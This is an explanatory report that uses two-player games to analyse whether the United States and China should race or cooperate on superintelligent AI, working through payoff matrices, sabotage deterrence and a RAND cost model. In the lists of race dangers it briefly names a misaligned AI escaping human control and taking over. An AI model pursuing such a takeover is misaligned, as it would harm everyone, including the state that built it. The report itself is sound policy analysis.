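# Racing or Cooperating on AI: Two-State Games, Beliefs and the Point at Which Defection Dominates

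## Races as two-player games

In an AI race, rival developers each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. When the rivals are two states, the common fear is that each will skimp on safety to save time, leaving both worse off than if neither had hurried. Analysts use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one decision-maker, to work out when that fear is justified. They reduce the race to two players with two options each and compare what each player gets in the four possible outcomes.

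*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is far more capable than that. *Loss of control* means that such a system acts outside meaningful human control, towards goals its makers did not intend. The paper lists it as the third danger of a race, after defeat by the rival and war, and the only one that was absent from earlier arms races. Unlike defeat, which hurts the loser, an uncontrolled superintelligence would also hurt the state that built it.

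### Two choices and four payoffs

Each state either cooperates, by holding back for the sake of safety, or races. Models define these choices differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, lets each country choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that moves resources away from reducing risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, so cooperating means halting development and racing means continuing it with standard precautions. If two states have already agreed to halt, racing means breaking that agreement.

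A government that continues at its ordinary pace could therefore count as a cooperator in the first model and a racer in the second. The same problem arises in diplomacy. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union set out the terms of détente, the easing of Cold War tension, in a joint agreement but defined "defection" from it very differently.

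A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is in the eyes of the state concerned, with everything it cares about counted in. Four letters cover the possibilities:

| State A's payoff | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | R | S |
| **A races** | T | P |

The letters come from game theorists' names for the payoffs: the *reward* for mutual cooperation, the *temptation* to race alone, the *punishment* when both race, and the *sucker's* payoff for holding back alone. In the simplest version, both states have the same four payoffs, and each chooses once without seeing the other's choice.

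### Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

Suppose that R is 3, T is 5, P is 1 and S is 0. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's *best response* to a choice by B is the option that gives A the higher payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by racing. Racing is the best response in both cases, so it is A's *dominant strategy*. B faces the same payoffs, so racing is B's dominant strategy too.

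Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a *Nash equilibrium* as a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The only equilibrium here is for both states to race, which gives them 1 each. Both would prefer to cooperate and get 3 each, but either could then get 5 by racing while the other cooperates.

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B cooperating. A's expected payoff is 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from racing and 3p from cooperating. Racing is ahead by 1 + p, which is never less than 1, so it is A's better choice whether its intelligence service puts p at 1% or 99%. More confidence in B's restraint widens the margin, because with these payoffs A gains 2 by racing instead of cooperating if B cooperates, but only 1 if B races.

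The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that, for this argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, not what the other side wants or whether it is rational.

Dominance depends only on the payoffs, so a dominant choice is better whatever a player believes about the other side. A belief threshold, a value of p at which the better choice switches, can exist only where neither choice is dominant. People who argue about whether Washington can trust Beijing have assumed, often without noticing, that racing isn't dominant. If it were, the answer wouldn't affect a choice made once.

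### Five orderings

A state's best response depends on whether R or T is larger if its rival cooperates, and on whether S or P is larger if its rival races. Assigning the values 0, 1, 3 and 5 to these four payoffs in different orders is enough to produce five games.

The game above, with T > R > P > S, is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor offers two suspects in separate cells the same deal. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so beliefs about the other player don't matter. Yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

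Exchange R and P, and the result is *deadlock* (T > P > R > S):

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing is dominant here too, by 5 to 1 and by 3 to 0, so a state's beliefs about what the other will do again don't affect its choice. But neither state regrets the result this time, since both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. Two governments that each thought the safety worries overblown and the benefits of speed large would be in the same position over AI, and negotiators could not offer them an outcome that both would prefer to racing.

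The *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma, comes from Rousseau. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but a man who runs after a passing rabbit gets a small meal and lets the stag escape. Here mutual cooperation is the best outcome of all:

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is to do whatever B does, so there are two equilibria, one with both cooperating and one with both racing. Belief now decides. Cooperating pays 5p and racing pays 1 + 2p. At p = 0.5 cooperation wins by 2.5 to 2, at p = 0.2 racing wins by 1.4 to 1, and the switch comes at one third. (These numbers also put T above P, as in Rousseau's story. The game needs only R > T, P > S and R > P.)

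*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A collision is the worst outcome for both, which puts P at the bottom (T > R > S > P):

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, each state's best response is the opposite of what the other does. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, count three equilibria: two in which one side races and the other gives way, and a third in which both choose at random with specific probabilities. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability p, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2p from cooperating and 5p from racing, so A should race at p = 0.5 and hold back at p = 0.2. In the stag hunt, A should do the opposite at each of these values. A promise of restraint that would bring about cooperation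 in a stag hunt would therefore give the rival a reason to race in chicken. Chicken's ordering of outcomes would fit a government that feared two reckless AI programmes at once more than it feared losing to one.

In *harmony*, finally, cooperation is dominant:

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating gives A a payoff of 5 instead of 1, or 3 instead of 0, depending on what B does, so A does not need to guess B's choice. Oye's example is the pure economic liberal, who thinks open markets are best whatever other countries do and is "more common on economics faculties than in trade ministries". An AI equivalent would be a state convinced that its own restraint made it safer even if its rival raced.

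The order of the payoffs is enough to establish dominance. Oye goes further and holds that, in theory, the sizes of the payoffs cannot matter in any game played once if their order stays the same. That seems too strong for a stag hunt in which the players are unsure of each other. If S in the stag hunt above falls from 0 to −9, the order is unchanged, but cooperating now has an expected payoff of 14p − 9, and A must be five-sixths sure that B will cooperate, where one third was enough before. Jervis (1978) makes the same point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go after the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions.

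The two states may also have different payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which racing is dominant for only one player, while the other would match whatever it expected the first to do. If the second player knows the first one's payoffs and believes it is rational, it will expect the first to race and will race too. Its choice still depends on what it expects, but the first player's payoffs determine that expectation.

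### From the arms race to AI

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, which was pursuing game theory for its possible uses in nuclear strategy. Most early applications of game theory to international politics were zero-sum, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) did much to change that. In a later preface, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought they were separable until he read the book.

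By the mid-1960s theorists were using the prisoner's dilemma to explain costly arms races that left neither side more secure. Zagare and Slantchev cite Glenn Snyder's 1971 work for a similar use of chicken, which became the standard model of a nuclear crisis. Jervis then compared the stag hunt, with disarmament as the stag, to the prisoner's dilemma in an article on how one state's efforts to protect itself can threaten others. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely with, in this report's notation, a higher R or S, a lower T or P, or a higher p. A higher p cannot make cooperation the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, as the margin of 1 + p showed, but Jervis was thinking of stag hunts and of prisoner's dilemmas that the same players face repeatedly.

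Jervis also found officials ranking outcomes in this way long before the theory existed. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The memorandum recommended building but never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that he thought strongly biased the analysis. In the present notation, it gave T, S and P but not R, which is needed to tell whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt.

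An observer also can't tell from behaviour alone which game two states are playing. States that race may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt where each expects the other to race. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken often fit international affairs badly, and that an analyst who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. "The AI race" may not even be a single game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that frames AI safety risks as games, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are illustrations, and nobody has measured the payoffs.

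### Two countries, one player each

The players in these models are nearly always the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify limiting the game to two players by citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent that ASI would require. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also treats the two countries as the primary actors. American politics is another reason for this choice. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Washington to start a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

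It is less clear whether China is running the same race. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger view, that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and almost nobody outside the West promotes it. On this view, the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

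If that is even partly right, a two-player game between Washington and Beijing leaves out much of the competition. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the pace of development and can always speed it up, though they acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. The assumption is easier to accept for speeding up than for slowing down, because a government that decides to cooperate has to make its companies comply, and each company is tempted to race and afraid of being the only one to stop.

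Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to oppose cancelling a weapons system, even in response to a rival's move. Jervis points out that decision-makers cannot bind their successors, so the rival must consider how a state's next leaders will rank the four outcomes as well as how its present leaders do.

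## What states stand to gain and lose

Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, so the payoffs in a model of one rest on the modeller's judgement of what each outcome would bring. That judgement depends mostly on six things. The *winner's advantage* is how much better off a state is if it develops the decisive system first than if its rival does. The loser might still share in the benefits, such as medicines or cheap goods, or it might get nothing. A race could end in loss of control. It could also provoke a *preventive war*, in which one state attacks to stop the other from becoming too strong. The people who run the winning system could gain dangerous power in their own country. Faster AI development also brings growth and scientific results along the way, whoever finishes first.

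| Component | Payoffs it mainly moves |
|---|---|
| Winner's advantage | Raises T and lowers S; in P, each state may finish first or second |
| Loser's share of benefits | Raises S, and P for the state that finishes second |
| Loss of control | Lowers T, P and S |
| Preventive war | Lowers T, P and S |
| Concentration of power at home | Lowers T, and P for the winner |
| Gains along the way | Raise T and P |

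A danger that appears as soon as either state races matters a lot when a state compares T with R, but much less when it compares P with S. This is because a state that races while its rival holds back creates the danger itself, whereas most of the danger already exists if the rival is racing.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks the case into four premises and then argues against it.

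The first premise is that AGI is near. If it were a century away, a government could leave the problem to its successors. When this argument was made, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away.

The second premise is that control of AGI brings a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every other power. AGI would do most or all human labour, and huge numbers of copies working together would speed up growth and invention until the leader's economy and technology gave it overwhelming military strength. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER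 WINS AI, WINS!" Many racers also expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. That would bring AGI sooner and make a small lead grow quickly.

The third premise is that a rival's victory would be intolerable. Aschenbrenner thought that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, because an authoritarian state with such a lead could end free elections and make its control of the population permanent. Even a less sinister rival would be a grave threat to national security if it could dominate everyone else. The last premise is that the rival is racing or soon will be.

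If all four hold, a state should refuse rules that slow its own developers, and it should try to slow its competitor's. The Manhattan Project-style programme that the U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024 fits this reasoning.

Most advocates of racing admit that the technology is dangerous, so they need a reason to reject a treaty. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two such reasons. Aschenbrenner argues that any government convinced enough to fear the risks would also believe that falling months behind could be permanent, so the temptation to break out of an agreement would be too strong. Hunter Ash, a commentator with no sympathy for the safety movement, argues that a state can build a nuclear bomb without using it, but that by the account of people who worry about AI, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a state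 that keeps its promise not to build AGI has nothing to retaliate with.

The value of a decisive lead puts T above R, and the severity of defeat puts P above S. The acknowledged dangers of racing keep R above P. This ordering is a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent as (R, T, P, S) = (3, 4, 2, 0).

### Dangers to the winner

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' premises but argue that these make a race dangerous for the state that wins it. They say a decisive military advantage would require superintelligence to arrive as a sudden leap, because other states could keep up or intervene during a gradual rise. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy.

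A rational Chinese government would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. It would have reason to strike data centres and chip plants before the system was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. First, China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no reason to race either. Second, the United States might conceal its progress, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Third, China might think it could still win, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. The United States faces a similar dilemma over espionage, because China keeps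 pace if it can steal the models and has more reason to attack if it can't.

They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it is worse if the racers are right. A system that can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces threatens its own builder once nobody controls it. The sudden leap the racers expect also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones.

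The third danger is domestic. The company, project leader or security agency that ran the system would have the same decisive advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy could lead to its end in the United States, especially if the project moved quickly and in secret.

All three dangers reduce T, the payoff that was supposed to make racing irresistible. If they reduce it below R, the game is a stag hunt, as Katzke and Futerman conclude. Their matrix gives the stag hunt payoffs (10, 2, 1, 0) only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the same numbers describe a harmony game.

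Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against someone who fully accepts its premises. A person who expects a large but not decisive lead can reject much of it, because the rival would have less reason to attack and there might be no sudden leap. But that person also lacks the main reason to race to superintelligence in particular. Katzke and Futerman treat a general technological lead over China as a separate policy that does not require such a race.

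The war argument is the weakest of the three. Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A cyberattack might not stop the rival's project either. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion could change Chinese leaders' minds. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If leaders believed him, they would have less to fear from a rival's project and less to gain from their own.

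### How much first place is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals. They picture AI capability as a ladder. A state on rung 30 might be able to dominate a rival on rung 15 but not one on rung 29, so the winner would need a large lead, which is hard to keep.

A lead in AI may be hard to keep or to turn into military power. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up than to pull ahead. Followers can also train their systems on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. On a five-level security scale, where only the top level withstands a determined attack by a well-resourced state, AI companies were at about level two or three in 2025. A losing rival could also sabotage the leader. And if robotics continues to develop slowly, military strength may still depend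 on how many drones and other weapons a country can manufacture.

An intelligence explosion might overcome these obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no government would hold the advantage. They conclude only that states should lower their estimate of the prize "modestly", which seems about right given that nobody can yet test these possibilities.

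Amodei holds that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why an advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

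If the loser can catch up, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. How bad losing is also depends on who wins. Some Americans expect a victorious democracy to leave other countries largely alone. But China's payoff for losing depends on what Beijing expects, and Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has written of using AI superiority to bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

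Authors even disagree about the gains along the way. Supporters of racing count earlier cures and faster growth as reasons to hurry. But Root assigns the highest economic growth to mutual cooperation, and Katzke and Futerman expect a race to divert resources from medical research and other civilian uses.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They list five that racing would increase:

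- misaligned AGI, with goals its makers did not intend, takes over;
- someone uses obedient AGI to seize power and abuse it;
- a state starts a preventive war;
- a series of AI-driven disruptions weakens societies until they collapse;
- people hand over more and more decisions to obedient systems until humans no longer control their institutions.

Learning how to make AI do what its makers want would remove only the first of the five risks. The five rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic has to answer each separately. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. However, only the part of that total that racing adds counts against racing.

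They revise the racers' matrix in three steps:

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race between two states is more dangerous than racers think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| First place may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is feasible and reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. The last row is a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the one in the previous section.

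After the first revision, racing is still dominant and the outcome is worse. After the second, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer dominant. This is strictly true, since a state now gets 3 from either choice if its rival cooperates. But if the rival races, racing still gets a state 1 and cooperating gets it 0, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. The game becomes a stag hunt only with the last change, from 3 to 5 in R, which rests on the benefits of cooperation. The five catastrophes, which take up much of the paper, do not make the game a stag hunt in these tables.

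Most of the five catastrophes also threaten a state that races alone, so T ought to fall along with P in the first revision. With T at 2, the game would already be a stag hunt. But the same catastrophes would also hit the state that held back, lowering S, so misplaced trust would do more harm. The doubts about domination raise S instead. If they raised it from 0 to 2 in the third row, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

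The value of R may also differ between the two states. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. A freeze worth 5 to the leading state could be worth much less to the one behind.

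### The racers' replies

A state that races can accept all these dangers but argue that they will arise anyway if its rival races, so its own racing adds little risk and may prevent defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is *certain* that its rival will race no matter what. They argue that such certainty is unwarranted, because racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and a state that holds back can still try to deter its rival or bargain with it. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that the first state's choice influences the second's, which can't happen in a game where both states move once, at the same time.

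Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would reduce the danger of losing control of AI. The leader could use some of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. It assumes that China would not attack while the American lead was growing, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Finally, the plan requires the US government to want to use its lead for safety, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

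Racers also argue that slowing AI slows safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and such systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety work consists of tests that reveal when a system is too dangerous to build or release, and these are of little use to a state that cannot risk stopping. Laws and treaties also take time, and better machine learning will not produce an agreement between the United States and China. The reply is strong on laws and treaties but less conclusive on technical research, because AI that could do years of safety work in weeks could make up for the lost time.

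Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", part of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could instead make relations between the powers more stable. If so, slowing down has a drawback that the matrices above leave out, and R is too high in all of them.

### Defeat or catastrophe

The hardest judgement is how to rank defeat by a rival against a catastrophe for everyone. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state cares above all about its own survival, and so treats extinction and subjection to an enemy as equally bad. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. If China builds it, the result will be either loss of control or Chinese domination. Building carries half the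 risk of a worst outcome, so the United States builds and accepts a 10% risk to all of humanity.

The result depends on ranking defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose that China would also lose control one time in ten. Holding back then means a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance of defeat. If defeat is only a fraction b as bad as catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.02 + 0.18b from holding back and 0.10 from building, so the United States should hold back if b is below four ninths.

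People have put b at very different values. Katzke and Futerman recall that when some feared the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said slavery under the Nazis was better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials who think like that could accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that states in a winner-takes-all race will regard lost sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the prospect of destruction will no longer deter them.

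A milder defeat doesn't always make cooperation easier. In *Part III* of a series on chips that could prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two states that already have an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Victory is worth at most 1.5, and a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a state that breaks the agreement wins the resulting race with probability w, its expected payoff is at most 1.5 × 0.9 × w. That is less than 1 when w is below 0.74, so a state would break the agreement only if it were at least about three-quarters sure of winning.

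Aarne and Petrie set the value of victory, U(W), at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value victory at between 2 and 10, and one content with what it had would value it at close to 1. The choice matters a great deal because raising U(W) to 2 lowers the limit on w to 0.56. A high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a state that was certain to win. The paper gives this threshold as 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when U(W) is 1.5.

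They concede that equating defeat with catastrophe is unrealistic, because states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs", and that correcting this could make racing more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the expected payoff from breaking the agreement becomes 0.9 × (0.5 + w), and the limit on w falls from 0.74 to 0.61. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a milder defeat favoured restraint because the state that held back risked defeat. Here the state that breaks the agreement might lose the race it starts, so a milder defeat makes defection more attractive.

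*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* goes further and removes the loser's payoff from the comparison between T and R, because a state can't lose to its rival when both hold back or when it races alone. If neither state builds, both get 0. A state that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. If the probability of losing control is d, T is (1 − d)W − dD, which is below R once d exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly where Ash puts it. If catastrophe is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%. The prospect of defeat still lowers S, which makes it more dangerous to trust a rival who might be racing.

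### Sabotage as a third choice

So far, the risk of war or sabotage has been included in the payoffs T, P and S. In practice, attacking is a choice a government makes, and Root includes sabotage as an option. In the simplest version of that model, the United States and China play once. Cooperation gives the most growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

A small example shows how a third choice can do this. The four upper-left payoffs below are A's payoffs in the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at, and the rest are invented. B's payoffs mirror A's.

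| A's payoff | B cooperates | B races | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| **A races** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **A sabotages** | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Sabotage is each state's best response whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 each. Without that option, they could have cooperated and got 5 each. Cooperation fails because a state gets 6 by sabotaging a rival that cooperates. If penalties for unprovoked sabotage reduced that payoff to 4, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium again, although mutual sabotage would remain one too.

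Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use sabotage to prevent a race. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a state attacks its rival's AI projects only if the rival makes a bid for dominance. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on China's data centres if China came close to a decisive system, and that Beijing or Moscow would do the same to an American project. Expecting this, each side might not try to build such a system.

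Such a threat could change even the racers' own matrix. Suppose the payoffs are (3, 4, 2, 0) and sabotage wrecks a lone racer's project with probability m, leaving that racer with 0. T becomes 4(1 − m), which is below R once m exceeds one quarter. Neither government is then tempted to race alone, even if neither worries about losing control of AI.

But the threat has to be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that it is not, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Escalation is a further problem. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* quotes the proposal as saying that if milder measures failed, physical attacks on data centres might follow and, in dire circumstances, broader hostilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better cybersecurity could leave missiles as the only effective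 threat, and that a government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden project was inside.

They also expect this kind of deterrence to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Governments that rely on AI to hold off a powerful enemy may also train it to seek power, which makes misalignment more likely. But deterrence would give safety researchers more time, and a race carries its own risk of nuclear war. They take no position on whether states should try deterrence.

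Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology advances. This is an alternative to racing, restraint and sabotage. In the terms used here, it would raise S, meaning that the United States would have less to lose by holding back if China turned out to be racing.

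## When racing is best whatever the rival does

The matrices so far used numbers picked to fit an argument. Abraham and colleagues instead calculate the four payoffs from a few quantities, so they can work out how large the prize must be, compared with the danger, for racing to be dominant.

### The RAND model

Each of the two countries chooses either the baseline or the accelerated pace, and then exactly one of them develops AGI. That country gets A, the present value of its expected gains from building and using AGI. The other gets B, its gains from adopting what its rival built. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to develop AGI first. If only one chooses the baseline pace, it finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

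Racing also harms both countries, even if only one of them races. The expected harm, c, covers loss of control, conflict between great powers and the misuse of AGI to make weapons. An extra 3% chance of a disaster valued at −100 counts as a harm of 3.

If both countries hold back, each expects the average of the two prizes:

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

A country that races alone raises its chance of getting A instead of B by 0.5 − x. That improvement is worth the *racing gain*:

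g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that holds back alone loses the same amount, because its chance of winning falls by 0.5 − x. If both race, their chances are equal again. The other three payoffs are therefore:

- T = R + g − c
- P = R − c
- S = R − g − c

P always exceeds S by g, so racing is the best response to a rival that races. When g > c, T also exceeds R, so racing is the best response to restraint too and is therefore dominant. Mutual racing still leaves each country worse off by c than mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When g < c, each country's best response is to match its rival's choice, as in a stag hunt.

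Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Then R is 6, and g is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Shared cost | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

When c is 1, a country gets 7 instead of 6 by racing against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3 by racing against another racer. When c is 3, racing against a cautious rival gets it 5 instead of 6, so holding back is better. Racing against another racer is still better than holding back, with a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The country's choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back.

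### What the result depends on

The prizes matter only through the gap between them. If A were 100 and B were 92, g would still be 2. In this model, therefore, neither country has a reason to race for cures and growth that would reach both whoever builds AGI.

The value of speed matters as much as the gap. If a lone cautious country's chance of winning falls from 25% to 5%, g rises to 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, and racing is dominant even when c is 3. But g cannot exceed half the gap, because racing can at most turn an even chance into a certainty. Half the gap is 4 in this example, so a shared cost above 4 rules out a prisoner's dilemma however much speed helps.

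Abraham and colleagues sometimes state their result more loosely, as a comparison between the risks of acceleration and the benefits of being first. That can mislead. When c is 3, the gap between first and second place is 8, nearly three times as large, yet racing isn't dominant. Racing improves a player's chance of coming first by only 25 percentage points, so the expected gain is 2, which is less than c. An official who weighed the full gap against the danger would overstate the gain from racing by a factor of four.

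The prize and the danger may also rise together, if Katzke and Futerman are right about loss of control. Suppose c is a fixed fraction k of the gap A − B. The gap then cancels out of the inequality, and racing is dominant when 0.5 − x is greater than k. If x is 0.25, k must be below 25%. A more decisive superintelligence would not strengthen the case for racing, because it would raise the prize and the danger in proportion. The RAND model treats the two as independent, which the paper lists among its limitations.

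### When a second racer adds danger

In the RAND model, c is the same whether one country races or both do, so racing is always the best response to racing. Abraham and colleagues note that two racers might be more dangerous than one, but they do not work out the consequences. The extension that follows is this report's own.

Let c1 be the cost to each country when one of them races, and c2 the extra cost to each when the second joins in. Then T is R + g − c1, S is R − g − c1, and P is R − c1 − c2. Racing is the best response to restraint when g > c1, and the best response to racing when g > c2. With R at 6 and g at 2, as before, four pairs of costs give four different games:

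| c1, c2 | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3, 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Harmony (cooperation is dominant) |

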